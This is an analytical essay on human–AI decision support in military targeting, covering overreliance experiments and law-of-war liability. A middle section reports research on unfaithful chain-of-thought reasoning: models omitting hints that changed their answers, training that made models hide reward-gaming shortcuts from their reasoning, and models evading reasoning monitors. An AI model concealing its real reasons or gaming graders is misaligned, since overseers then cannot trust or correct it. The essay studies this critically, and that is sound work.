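### Averages across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average.

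The result depended more on whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, in which the AI was right 73% of the time. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to distrust advice about it. If so, an officer who reads drone footage well may improve on an AI's label for an image, but will probably add little to a score calculated from phone records.

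Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same body of work, from 74 papers. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. When people had both explanations and this feedback, person and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (g = 0.30). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can learn from results how far to rely on the AI.

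The positive figure is based on 24 results, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. No study varied the feedback itself, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Bansal and colleagues, for example, told participants after each review whether their answer was right. Those participants beat both the AI and people working alone, by about the same margin with and without explanations.

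If feedback does matter, targeting is a bad place to rely on explanations, because officers may never get that feedback. Armed forces could provide some in training by using old cases in which investigators later established what was in the building.

### Advice from language models

A language model can generate fluent explanations for almost any answer, including wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people answers to factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, and half the answers were wrong. The researchers prepared the answers in 2024 with GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed, and added an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

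| Added to the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages accuracy on the right and wrong answers. Explanations again raised acceptance of both. Links to sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, although people clicked a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When a wrong answer had no explanation, links added about half a minute to the time people spent on the question.

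Links also made people more confident, even when the model's answer was wrong. When the model answered incorrectly and gave no explanation, links raised average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, although only 32% of participants' final answers were right. Links can therefore improve accuracy and still leave people overconfident.

The high acceptance of wrong answers partly reflects the difficulty of the questions. Kim and colleagues took them from books of surprising facts and kept those that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so some participants would have chosen the wrong answer without any advice. Explanations may have been most useful when they contradicted themselves, since a contradiction within the text is very easy to check. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, for instance by giving population figures that refuted the claim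 about Brazil, and people accepted those answers less often.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed participants an AI's answer and its explanation one at a time to separate their effects. The 27 participants worked on puzzles in which they had to identify the missing panel in a pattern. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing its explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation did not make them more accurate.

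In another of their experiments, explanations from a language model helped a great deal. Eighty people answered LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was right on 60% of the questions selected. Those who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%, better than the model itself. People who saw explanations still missed more than half of the model's wrong answers, correcting 47.5% of them, compared with 27.5% for those without explanations.

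The effort of checking may explain the difference between the two tasks. Everything a reader needs to test an LSAT argument is on the page, and a written explanation leads the reader through it. A written description of a visual pattern is harder to use, because the reader has to match each phrase to part of the picture. But effort can't be the whole explanation, because Cohen and colleagues also tried expert-written explanations of LSAT questions, borrowed from Bansal and colleagues, and people who saw those scored only 55.5%. The result needs repeating before anyone designs a military system around it, because each group had only 20 people and Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistics for accuracy and for the correction of errors, one of which is probably a copying mistake.

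Neither Kim and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues tested professionals in their own field, and the evidence on professionals comes from other kinds of advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. They also cite a 2023 study in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their experience. Explanations may also help experts less than novices. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in tutoring, found that explanations could improve performance, particularly among novices. In the Israeli experiments on strike approvals, more detailed information made military personnel more accepting of the system's advice, but this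 result concerns trust rather than accuracy.

### Judging before seeing the advice

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, divides the remedies for overreliance into those that help people understand the system and those that make them consider the evidence for themselves. The second group includes cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists or compulsory pauses, which interrupt people's quick judgements and push them to think. Clinicians used them long before AI advice became common.

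In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forms of forced reflection on 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. One group recorded an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. A second group waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only on request. For comparison, other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately.

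When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in the forcing groups followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the advice immediately. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. But people with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

Accuracy over all the meals was almost the same, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. These figures imply that people in the forcing groups did worse when the AI was right, scoring about 67% instead of 72%. Doing better when the AI is wrong but worse when it is right gains little in a quiz about food. It could be worthwhile in targeting if wrongly attacking a house is much worse than postponing an attack on a real target, though sometimes that target is a launcher about to fire.

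People tended to trust and like a system less when it helped them do better on cases where the AI was wrong. A headquarters that chose software based on user preference might therefore reject the designs that best protect against bad advice. Forced reflection also helped more, on average, when people enjoyed demanding mental work.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so their experiment does not show that judging first works better than waiting. The West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues cannot show this either, because every cadet judged first.

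Judging first can also take a long time, because the officer has to do the task without help. At 40 minutes each, 50 warehouses would take more than 33 hours. Spending two minutes on each would take an hour and 40 minutes, but such a quick first impression may be of little use. Officers may also find it hard to abandon a first judgement. In the pattern puzzles, each extra point of confidence in a participant's first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's conflicting answer. This reluctance to switch is sensible only if confident people are more often right. Whatever its effect on the decision, a recorded first judgement shows what the officer thought before the software could influence it, which may help a later investigation.

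### Evidence against the advice

A system can also show evidence against its own recommendation. Bansal and colleagues tested a version of this by highlighting the evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The experiment on Miller's evaluative AI also found no improvement in decisions.

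Jovchevski and colleagues recommend "defeaters", built-in signals that challenge the system's output. The idea comes from a 2025 paper by Herman Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the data or the system's reliability, such as a warning that the label "military storage" is six years old. A rebutting defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion, such as an aid agency's delivery schedule that matches the lorries. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters as a remedy for automation bias because they challenge the recommendation directly.

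Jovchevski and colleagues report no trial of defeaters, but the maze line that turned blue after crossing a wall was close to an undercutting defeater. It worked perfectly on a very small group, and it never gave a false alarm. A targeting system would have to detect its own likely mistakes, and its warnings would sometimes be wrong. If every nomination carried three warnings that each took a minute to consider, 50 nominations would add two and a half hours of work. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that too many defeaters could overload people or teach them to ignore the warnings.

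### Questions from a machine

Reflection machines prompt users with questions instead of giving them more evidence. The psychologist Pim Haselager and others developed the idea for medical decision support. In targeting, the questions might be why the software picked this warehouse, what else could explain the lorries, or what information the officer has about the district that the software lacks. Jovchevski and colleagues think people are less likely to defer to such a machine, because it prompts them to think rather than giving them an answer to accept as true. This seems only partly right, since a question about the lorries can draw attention away from who sleeps in the building.

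Jovchevski and colleagues propose using reflection machines at stages of an operation where someone has both the authority and the time to think, rather than when people must decide in seconds. They admit that officers could come to answer the machines' questions as a formality, and suggest unpredictable follow-up questions to prevent this.

The closest experimental test comes from office work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to complete writing tasks with an AI that wrote a plan and then a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, a third answered both kinds, and a control group answered none.

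The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort. Asking both kinds of question was no better and may have done harm. Yet participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. If a result about writing carries over to targeting at all, the better question for the warehouse would be "What does this nomination assume about the lorries?" rather than "What if the lorries belonged to someone else?"

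Ghosh and colleagues also came closer than most to studying how people weigh reasons, because their questions made participants examine the grounds of a plan. But they mainly measured whether people changed their assessments and whether they relied too much on the AI. Someone can change an assessment for a good reason or because the question made them nervous.

### Second reviewers and minimum times

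None of these experiments included a second reviewer who judged each case without knowing the first reviewer's answer. Linda Skitka found that pairs made automation errors about as often as individuals, which gives some reason to doubt that a second reviewer would help. Independence would probably help, but not with errors in the data that both reviewers see. Reviewing every case twice would also turn an eight-hour shift of nominations into 16 hours of officers' time. A headquarters could reduce this by sending only some cases to the second reviewer, such as houses and buildings near a clinic.

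A minimum review time would take up less of a shift. If the software disabled the approval button for 30 seconds on each of 50 nominations, the delay would add at most 25 minutes. Buçinca and colleagues tested a 30-second wait before the advice appeared, which gave people a chance to form their own view. An officer who has already seen the recommendation can wait out the delay without checking anything. On the account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, a minimum time removes part of the reward for hurrying but does not make checking easier. It should therefore work best when the display contains something that an officer can check in the time available.

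Officers also need a reason to use that time. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment from 2000 by Skitka's group in which people made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Being answerable for a different part of the task did not have this effect. An officer who has to account for the number of nominations processed may therefore wait out the 30 seconds and approve the target anyway.

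## Can a language model's written reasoning be taken as its reasons?

A language model seems to give reasons for its recommendations, which a bare score does not. Asked whether a brigade should cross a river by the bridge or the ford, it can write a page of argument before recommending one. An officer who doubts the argument can then ask about the mud on the far bank. Developers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, and they train "reasoning models" to produce it before answering. If it described what actually produced the recommendation, the model's opacity would be much less of a problem.

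American forces already use language models for staff work. Drinkall lists several programmes, including Thunderforge, which the Pentagon awarded in March 2025 to a team that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. It is meant to draft operations plans and orders, and to play out courses of action in automated wargames, initially for the commands responsible for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reported in March 2026 that military planners had used Anthropic's tools for the raid into Venezuela on 3 January, and that the company found out only afterwards. An Anthropic official said the chief worry was that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. The article does not describe what the tools contributed to the raid, which could be anything from comparing plans to editing documents.

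### Planting a hint

Researchers usually cannot directly observe what produced a model's answer. They therefore test whether a chain of thought is faithful by introducing a known influence on the answer and checking whether the text mentions it.

In the river crossing, a tester might give the model the staff's reports on the terrain and the enemy, and the model might recommend the bridge. The tester then submits the same reports with one extra sentence, "The commander favours the ford," and the model recommends the ford. The written reasoning includes the firm riverbed, the cover from trees and the enemy guns within range of the bridge, but not the commander's preference. All three points were already in the reports when the model recommended the bridge.

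A single switch could be chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. The tester therefore repeats the comparison on 200 old planning problems, each time adding a preference for an option the model had not chosen. Suppose the recommendation moves to the favoured option in 60 of them, and the reasoning gives the commander's preference as a reason in 24 of those 60:

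faithfulness rate = 24 / 60 = 40%

The other 140 problems do not count, because the model did not switch to the hinted answer. In 36 of the 200 problems (18%), the staff would read an argument for the commander's preferred option with no sign that the hint had prompted it. A commander who took that argument as independent support would be counting his or her own opinion twice, as with the copied intelligence report.

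*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes other tests that alter the reasoning itself and check whether the answer changes as expected. A tester might change "firm riverbed" to "soft riverbed" partway through the written reasoning. If the model still recommends the ford, the riverbed may not have affected the recommendation, or it may have been one of several reasons that were each sufficient.

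### Results since 2023

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early work. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that language models followed biased cues in a prompt, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and wrote explanations that never mentioned them. In 2025, Anthropic researchers planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions for two newer reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. When a hint changed the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so apparent thoroughness was not evidence of faithfulness.

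Young repeated the test on 12 publicly released models that anyone can run. The hints all pointed to wrong answers. Young used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint or only mentioned it. By that standard, the models' faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the average was 69.7% over 10,276 changed answers. A second method counted any reasoning that contained certain keywords and used three other models to judge the rest.

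| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then three models |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The first two hints have obvious counterparts in a headquarters, where staff might paste in yesterday's plan or mention what the commander thinks. They also had the lowest rates in the judge's assessment. The two figures for the professor probably differ so much because the reasoning often mentioned the professor but then argued for the answer on other grounds. Similarly, an officer who searched a page of reasoning for the commander's name might find it without learning that the commander's view had determined the answer.

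DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge defined acknowledgement more broadly. The difference is too large to assume that a percentage from either test would apply to a military system. Both studies found that the reasoning often leaves out a hint that changed the answer. On Young's main measure, this happened in about one in ten answers given with a written hint.

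Young also compared the models' reasoning with their final answers. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement, but brevity may explain much of the gap, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. A commander who reads only the final recommendation will still miss any influences that appear only in the reasoning.

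### Training on the reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful if it scores the reasoning as well as the result. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates this effect from a small training run, separate from Google's production models. The results, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), concern shortcuts, meaning ways of gaming the test that grades the work, such as writing code that passes the checks without solving the problem.

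Over the run, words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the 61% drop.

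Even at the end, nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning. But an armed force that adapted a model for staff work could put the same pressure on the model's reasoning. If its reviewers marked down reasoning that mentioned pleasing the commander, the model might learn to stop mentioning that aim while still being influenced by it.

### What readable reasoning is good for

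*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour shows promise, even though it will miss some cases, as every known method of oversight does. The paper also warns that the opportunity to monitor reasoning in this way may be fragile.

Hint tests may understate how much a model's written reasoning reveals about harder tasks. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing out any steps, so its written reasoning may have little to do with the answer. A model scheduling 40 convoys over three roads may need to write down when each road is busy. If later steps depend on those notes, a reader can follow how the model made the schedule, and a mistake in the notes should show up in the result.

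Models need to write down less of their reasoning than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the same research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A model probably still needs written working to plan a whole campaign, but it may not need any to choose between a bridge and a ford.

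Officers can check the factual claims in a chain of thought whether or not it is faithful. Engineers can test the riverbed, and intelligence staff can confirm whether the guns reach the bridge. A sound case for the ford remains sound even if the model produced it only because of the commander's preference. People also give good arguments for choices they made for other reasons.

Checking the facts in a model's written reasoning does not reveal which facts the model left out. If three facts favour the ford and three favour the bridge, reasoning that lists only the first three can still be true. An officer who verified those three would become more confident in the ford without learning anything about the bridge. Washington Technology cites a Princeton paper that found a similar effect in a popular chatbot, whose default replies made people more confident but no closer to the truth.

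### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model between input and output. Their most convincing method is to change an internal state and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their map of the model's internal features suggested that the model represented "Texas" before it produced "Austin". When they replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

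This is good evidence for one step in a short chain. But the mapping took much human effort for each prompt, and a recommendation based on twenty pages of reports would involve many more steps.

Probes are quicker to use. A probe is a small program that learns from labelled examples to recognise a pattern in a model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to detect when a hint had changed a model's answer but the reasoning did not mention the hint. Before the model wrote anything, the probes could tell a hint-driven case from another 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes applied after the reasoning outperformed GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the whole text.

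Mirtaheri and Belkin used models with four to eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They also knew which hints they had planted, whereas a headquarters would have to guess in advance which influences to train its probes on. A probe that detected the influence of the commander's preference might miss the effect of the order in which the staff listed the options.

Natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into English, may not avoid this problem. One network describes the activations, a second tries to recreate them from the description, and training rewards a close match. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an internal state and still be wrong about what that state does. If the translation mentioned a firm riverbed, the staff would still need to test whether that information had affected the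 model's advice.

In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether interpretability tools help to explain models' ordinary behaviour. They looked for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, Google's Gemma model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 after they renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked a stronger language model to predict the effects of such edits, with and without three interpretability tools, including a natural language autoencoder.

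None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that the first caused the second. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers had trained a hidden habit into a model. A model's staff advice is probably closer to the ordinary behaviour Karvonen and colleagues studied, so these tools cannot yet be relied on to confirm the model's stated reasons for it.

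Their results are also a reason for caution about follow-up questions. They trained models to predict how edits would change their own answers, and the models improved. But a different model trained on the same data predicted those changes just as well, so there was no sign that a model has special access to its own workings. When an officer asks why the model recommended the ford, the reply is new text that may be no better than an informed outsider's guess.

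### Testing the advice before the briefing

Editing the prompt is a better check than any of these tools, and a staff can do it without access to the model's internals. For the river crossing, the staff could leave out the commander's preference, list the options in a different order, and then alter the reports one fact at a time. If reporting a soft riverbed changes the advice from the ford to the bridge, the riverbed mattered, as stated in the written reasoning. If the advice changes only when the staff deletes the commander's preference, they have found an influence missing from the written reasoning.

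Karvonen and colleagues ran five to 15 experiments for each behaviour, or 150 to 450 runs at 30 runs per experiment. A staff with several days and access to the same version of the model could do this, but it would be impossible for a commander with four minutes.

Even without these tests, a commander can dispute the claims about the riverbed and the guns, and ask the staff to make the case for the bridge. A score gives the commander no such claims to dispute. If the crossing goes wrong, the saved page can help show what advice the commander received, but it cannot prove on its own why the model recommended the ford.

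## What does the law of war require a commander to have weighed?

A commander who acts on a language model's argument, or on a score with no explanation, has the same legal duties as one who relies on a human staff. The main written source of those duties is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Some of the duties are hard to carry out without deliberating. But courts usually ask whether a reasonable commander could have made the decision, and a decision can pass that test even if nobody deliberated.

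### Duties before an attack

Article 48 requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, a building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances. Correctly labelling a building as an ammunition store is therefore not enough. If the enemy has already emptied it, the commander has to consider whether destroying it would achieve anything.

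Under the precautions in Article 57, the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, as Queguiner explains in the ICRC's journal. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Software can therefore raise the standard by making more checks feasible. Checking a warehouse against an aid agency's register might once have taken a day of telephone calls. If the warehouse and the register are in one database, the check takes seconds, and a commander would struggle to call it unfeasible.

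The rule of proportionality in Article 51 counts only a concrete and direct military advantage. It compares the expected advantage with the expected civilian harm, so a strike can be unlawful even if it happens to kill nobody, and lawful even if it kills twenty people whose presence nobody could have foreseen. Article 57 obliges commanders to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. This duty comes closest to requiring deliberation, because commanders can carry it out only if they are able to change their minds.

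The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not ratified Protocol I, but they are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law. According to the ICRC, customary rules on the conduct of hostilities exist alongside the Protocol and cover civil wars as well as wars between states. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, notes that the duty to take precautions is Rule 15 in the ICRC's study of customary law. The United States accepts distinction and proportionality but has criticised the study's methods, so lawyers cannot assume that it accepts every detail of the treaty's wording.

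### From honest judgement to reasonable use of information

Later judgments of a commander's decision usually start from the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whom an American tribunal tried at Nuremberg. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reprints much of the judgment. In autumn 1944 Rendulic's army retreated from Finland into the Norwegian province of Finnmark, with Soviet troops in pursuit. It had lost about half its strength, and cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. Rendulic removed the population and destroyed housing, bridges and ports to keep the Soviet forces from using them, but they did not follow as far as he had feared.

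The tribunal accepted that, in retrospect, the destruction may well have been unnecessary, but it acquitted Rendulic on this charge because it had to "judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". It relied on the gun emplacements and foxholes still visible in Finnmark as evidence of what he had believed, since they showed that his troops had expected an attack.

In the Rendulic case, the tribunal excused a commander's faulty conclusion on the condition that he had exercised judgement "after giving consideration to all the factors and existing possibilities". Lawyers often quote the case as protection against hindsight. Read literally, it offers less protection to a commander who approved a recommendation without considering anything than to one who deliberated and got it wrong.

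Later courts put more weight on reasonableness. *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), a trial judgement of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), concerned the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. The judges considered an attack disproportionate if a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Military lawyers usually call this hypothetical person the reasonable military commander.

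The *Galić* formula protects civilians from an honest but careless officer better than a test of honesty alone would, but it also makes the officer's actual thinking less important. If an officer approves a strike in 20 seconds without weighing anything, and a careful officer with the same file would also have approved it, the strike was not disproportionate, though the first officer may have neglected the duty to verify.

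### Facts the system held but did not show

Suppose an aid agency has told the armed forces that it is using the warehouse. The notice is in a database that feeds the decision-support system, but the commander's screen shows only "ammunition store, 0.87". Whether the notice was "available" depends on how broadly a court reads the word.

On the narrowest reading, only what the commander knew counts. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), a policy note on these systems, describes the test as a good-faith assessment based on information "known" to the commander at the time. The narrowest reading would reward forces for building screens that show commanders very little. The widest reading would count everything on the armed force's computers, which is unfair to a commander with four minutes and 179 data sources.

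The *Galić* formula suggests something in between, because a person can make reasonable use only of information they can get. Britain took a similar position when it ratified the Protocol, declaring that commanders have to base their decisions on the information from all sources that is "reasonably available" to them. The notice was available if it was one click away and the commander had a day, but probably not if finding it meant searching several databases by hand during a battle.

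The Hostages judgment also limits how far a commander can plead ignorance. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission, the tribunal held that an army commander cannot ordinarily deny knowledge of reports received at headquarters, and must ask for more information where a report looks inadequate "on its face" or incomplete. A score without sources, dates or error rates arguably looks inadequate. But the tribunal was discussing generals who governed occupied territory and reports that staff had sent for their benefit. Database entries are not addressed to a commander, so the comparison better supports a duty to question a bare score than treating the commander as knowing everything in the database.

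The hardest case is a display that looks complete but leaves something out. If the screen lists five sources and doesn't show that the software dropped a sixth, a reasonable commander may have no reason to ask whether any are missing. The failure then lies with whoever designed or approved the display. A state can breach its duty to take feasible precautions even when no individual has committed a crime, so it could still be responsible for the missing notice.

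### Two hundred metres

The case of Croatian general Ante Gotovina shows how hard it is to infer what commanders intended from where their shells landed. In August 1995 his forces shelled Knin and three other towns during Operation Storm, an offensive to retake the Krajina region from Serb forces. His order included "putting the towns" under artillery fire. His artillery chief, Marko Rajčić, testified that this meant shelling military targets already identified in the towns. Prosecutors argued that the towns themselves were the targets.

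In the trial judgement, ICTY (2011), the judges tried to settle the matter by measuring distances. They treated any shell that landed within 200 metres of a legitimate target as aimed at that target. At least 900 shells and rockets had hit Knin, and at least 50, or about 6%, had landed in civilian areas 300 to 700 metres from the nearest identified target. The judges concluded that these were too many, too distant and too widely spread to be errors, so the gunners must have fired at civilian areas deliberately. They used this finding to reject Rajčić's explanation of the order, and sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison.

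They had heard three estimates of the artillery's accuracy, none of which was 200 metres.

| Witness | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Konings, artillery expert | For a comparable gun at 14.5 km, up to 55 metres from internal causes, plus 18 to 60 metres for each external cause, such as wind |
| Rajčić, Croatian artillery chief | About 70 to 75 metres in distance for a gun at 26 km |
| Leslie, UN officer with artillery experience | Within 400 metres would be acceptable for a first shot |

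Konings named four external causes of error: muzzle velocity, wind, air temperature and air density. If each pushed a shell 60 metres in the same direction, adding the 55 metres would put it 295 metres off. If the errors were independent, the standard way of combining them would give about 132 metres. The same testimony can therefore support a margin well above or well below 200 metres. The guns firing at Knin were also 25 to 27 kilometres away, a distance at which errors would be larger.

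The appeal judges unanimously held that the trial court had derived its margin wrongly, as the ICTY's *Judgement Summary* records. The full appeal judgement, ICTY (2012), found no link between the margin and the evidence. The appeal judges also objected that the trial court had applied one margin to all four towns, although the distance to the guns varied by up to eight kilometres. By three votes to two, they held that the finding of unlawful shelling could not be upheld without the margin. The order was ambiguous, some artillery reports were incomplete or in code, and witnesses under fire could have misjudged where shells landed. Gotovina and his co-defendant, Mladen Markač, were released.

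Voudouri, in *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, reprints part of Judge Carmel Agius's dissent. The majority thought some shells that landed far from fixed targets might have been aimed at moving vehicles, since one had hit a police car. Agius asked how artillery accurate enough to hit a moving car could miss fixed targets by hundreds of metres. His question is a good one, but the single hit could also have been luck.

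The majority was right that nobody can infer intention from a miss without knowing how often the weapon misses anyway. The same applies to a decision-support system. If tests show that 10% of its nominations are wrong under present conditions, officers relying on it honestly would wrongly attack about ten houses in a hundred strikes, and thirty would need another explanation. If nobody knows whether the error rate was 10% or 30%, an investigator can infer little from the thirty houses about the officers who approved the strikes.

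But a high error rate is a risky defence. The trial judges noted that if inaccuracy really explained misses of up to 700 metres, a court would have to consider whether forces could use such weapons against targets inside a town. A commander who blames a wrong strike on unreliable software may likewise have to explain the decision to use it.

The trial judges came closest to judging deliberation when they considered the shelling of Serb leader Milan Martić's apartment. Croatian gunners fired twelve shells at his building from about 25 kilometres away. Rajčić conceded that the chance of hitting Martić was very slight, but testified that the army had wanted to pressure him and had taken proportionality into account. The trial judges thought the risk to civilians was excessive and inferred that the army had paid "little or no regard" to it. The appeal judges gave this finding little weight because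 the trial judges had not concretely assessed the military advantage or established what damage or casualties resulted. A written estimate from that morning could have shown whether anyone had compared the risk with the advantage.

### Proving a state of mind

An unlawful attack is not always a war crime. In *Galić*, the ICTY held that the attacker must have acted "wilfully", which includes recklessness but excludes negligence. A commander who attacks a warehouse containing only aid workers and their supplies, believing it to be a military target, would not meet this standard if the mistake was only negligent.

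| State of mind | What the officer did | Wilful? | What could prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Knew who was inside and approved the strike | Yes | Messages or witnesses showing what the officer knew |
| Recklessness | Read a warning that only aid workers might be inside, and accepted that risk | Yes | Evidence that the warning appeared and the officer took it in |
| Negligence | Never opened the page with the warning | No | Evidence that a careful officer would have opened it |

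Opacity makes recklessness harder to prove. It can also mean that the officer was not reckless, because an officer cannot consciously accept a risk that the system never revealed. The less a screen shows about doubts and contrary evidence, the more likely a wrong approval will count as negligence at worst. This gives armed forces and their suppliers a perverse incentive to keep warnings off the screen.

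Knowing a system's general error rate may not make an officer reckless either. An officer who approves a name from a list known to be 10% wrong accepts some possibility of killing a civilian, but so does anyone who approves an attack, and the judges in *Galić* required more. Although a person must be treated as a civilian when in doubt, prosecutors must show that no reasonable person could have believed the target was a combatant. An officer with a well-tested system might reasonably believe this of each name, while the commanders who set the policy know that thousands of names are wrong. Criminal law handles this badly because it mostly examines one attack at a time.

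The *Galić* judgement is not entirely consistent on negligence, because it also says that the attacker must have been aware, or "should have been aware", that the victims were civilians, which sounds close to negligence. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court sets a higher bar for convicting someone of a disproportionate attack, because it requires the attacker to have known that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive.

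Superiors can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. According to the trial judgement in Gotovina's case, a superior has enough knowledge to be guilty if he had information alarming enough to justify further inquiry, and deliberately not inquiring is no defence. But the superior is guilty in this way only if a subordinate committed a crime. Software cannot commit one, and a negligent officer who trusted it may not have committed one either, so the superior could escape liability for the strike.

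### The duty to investigate

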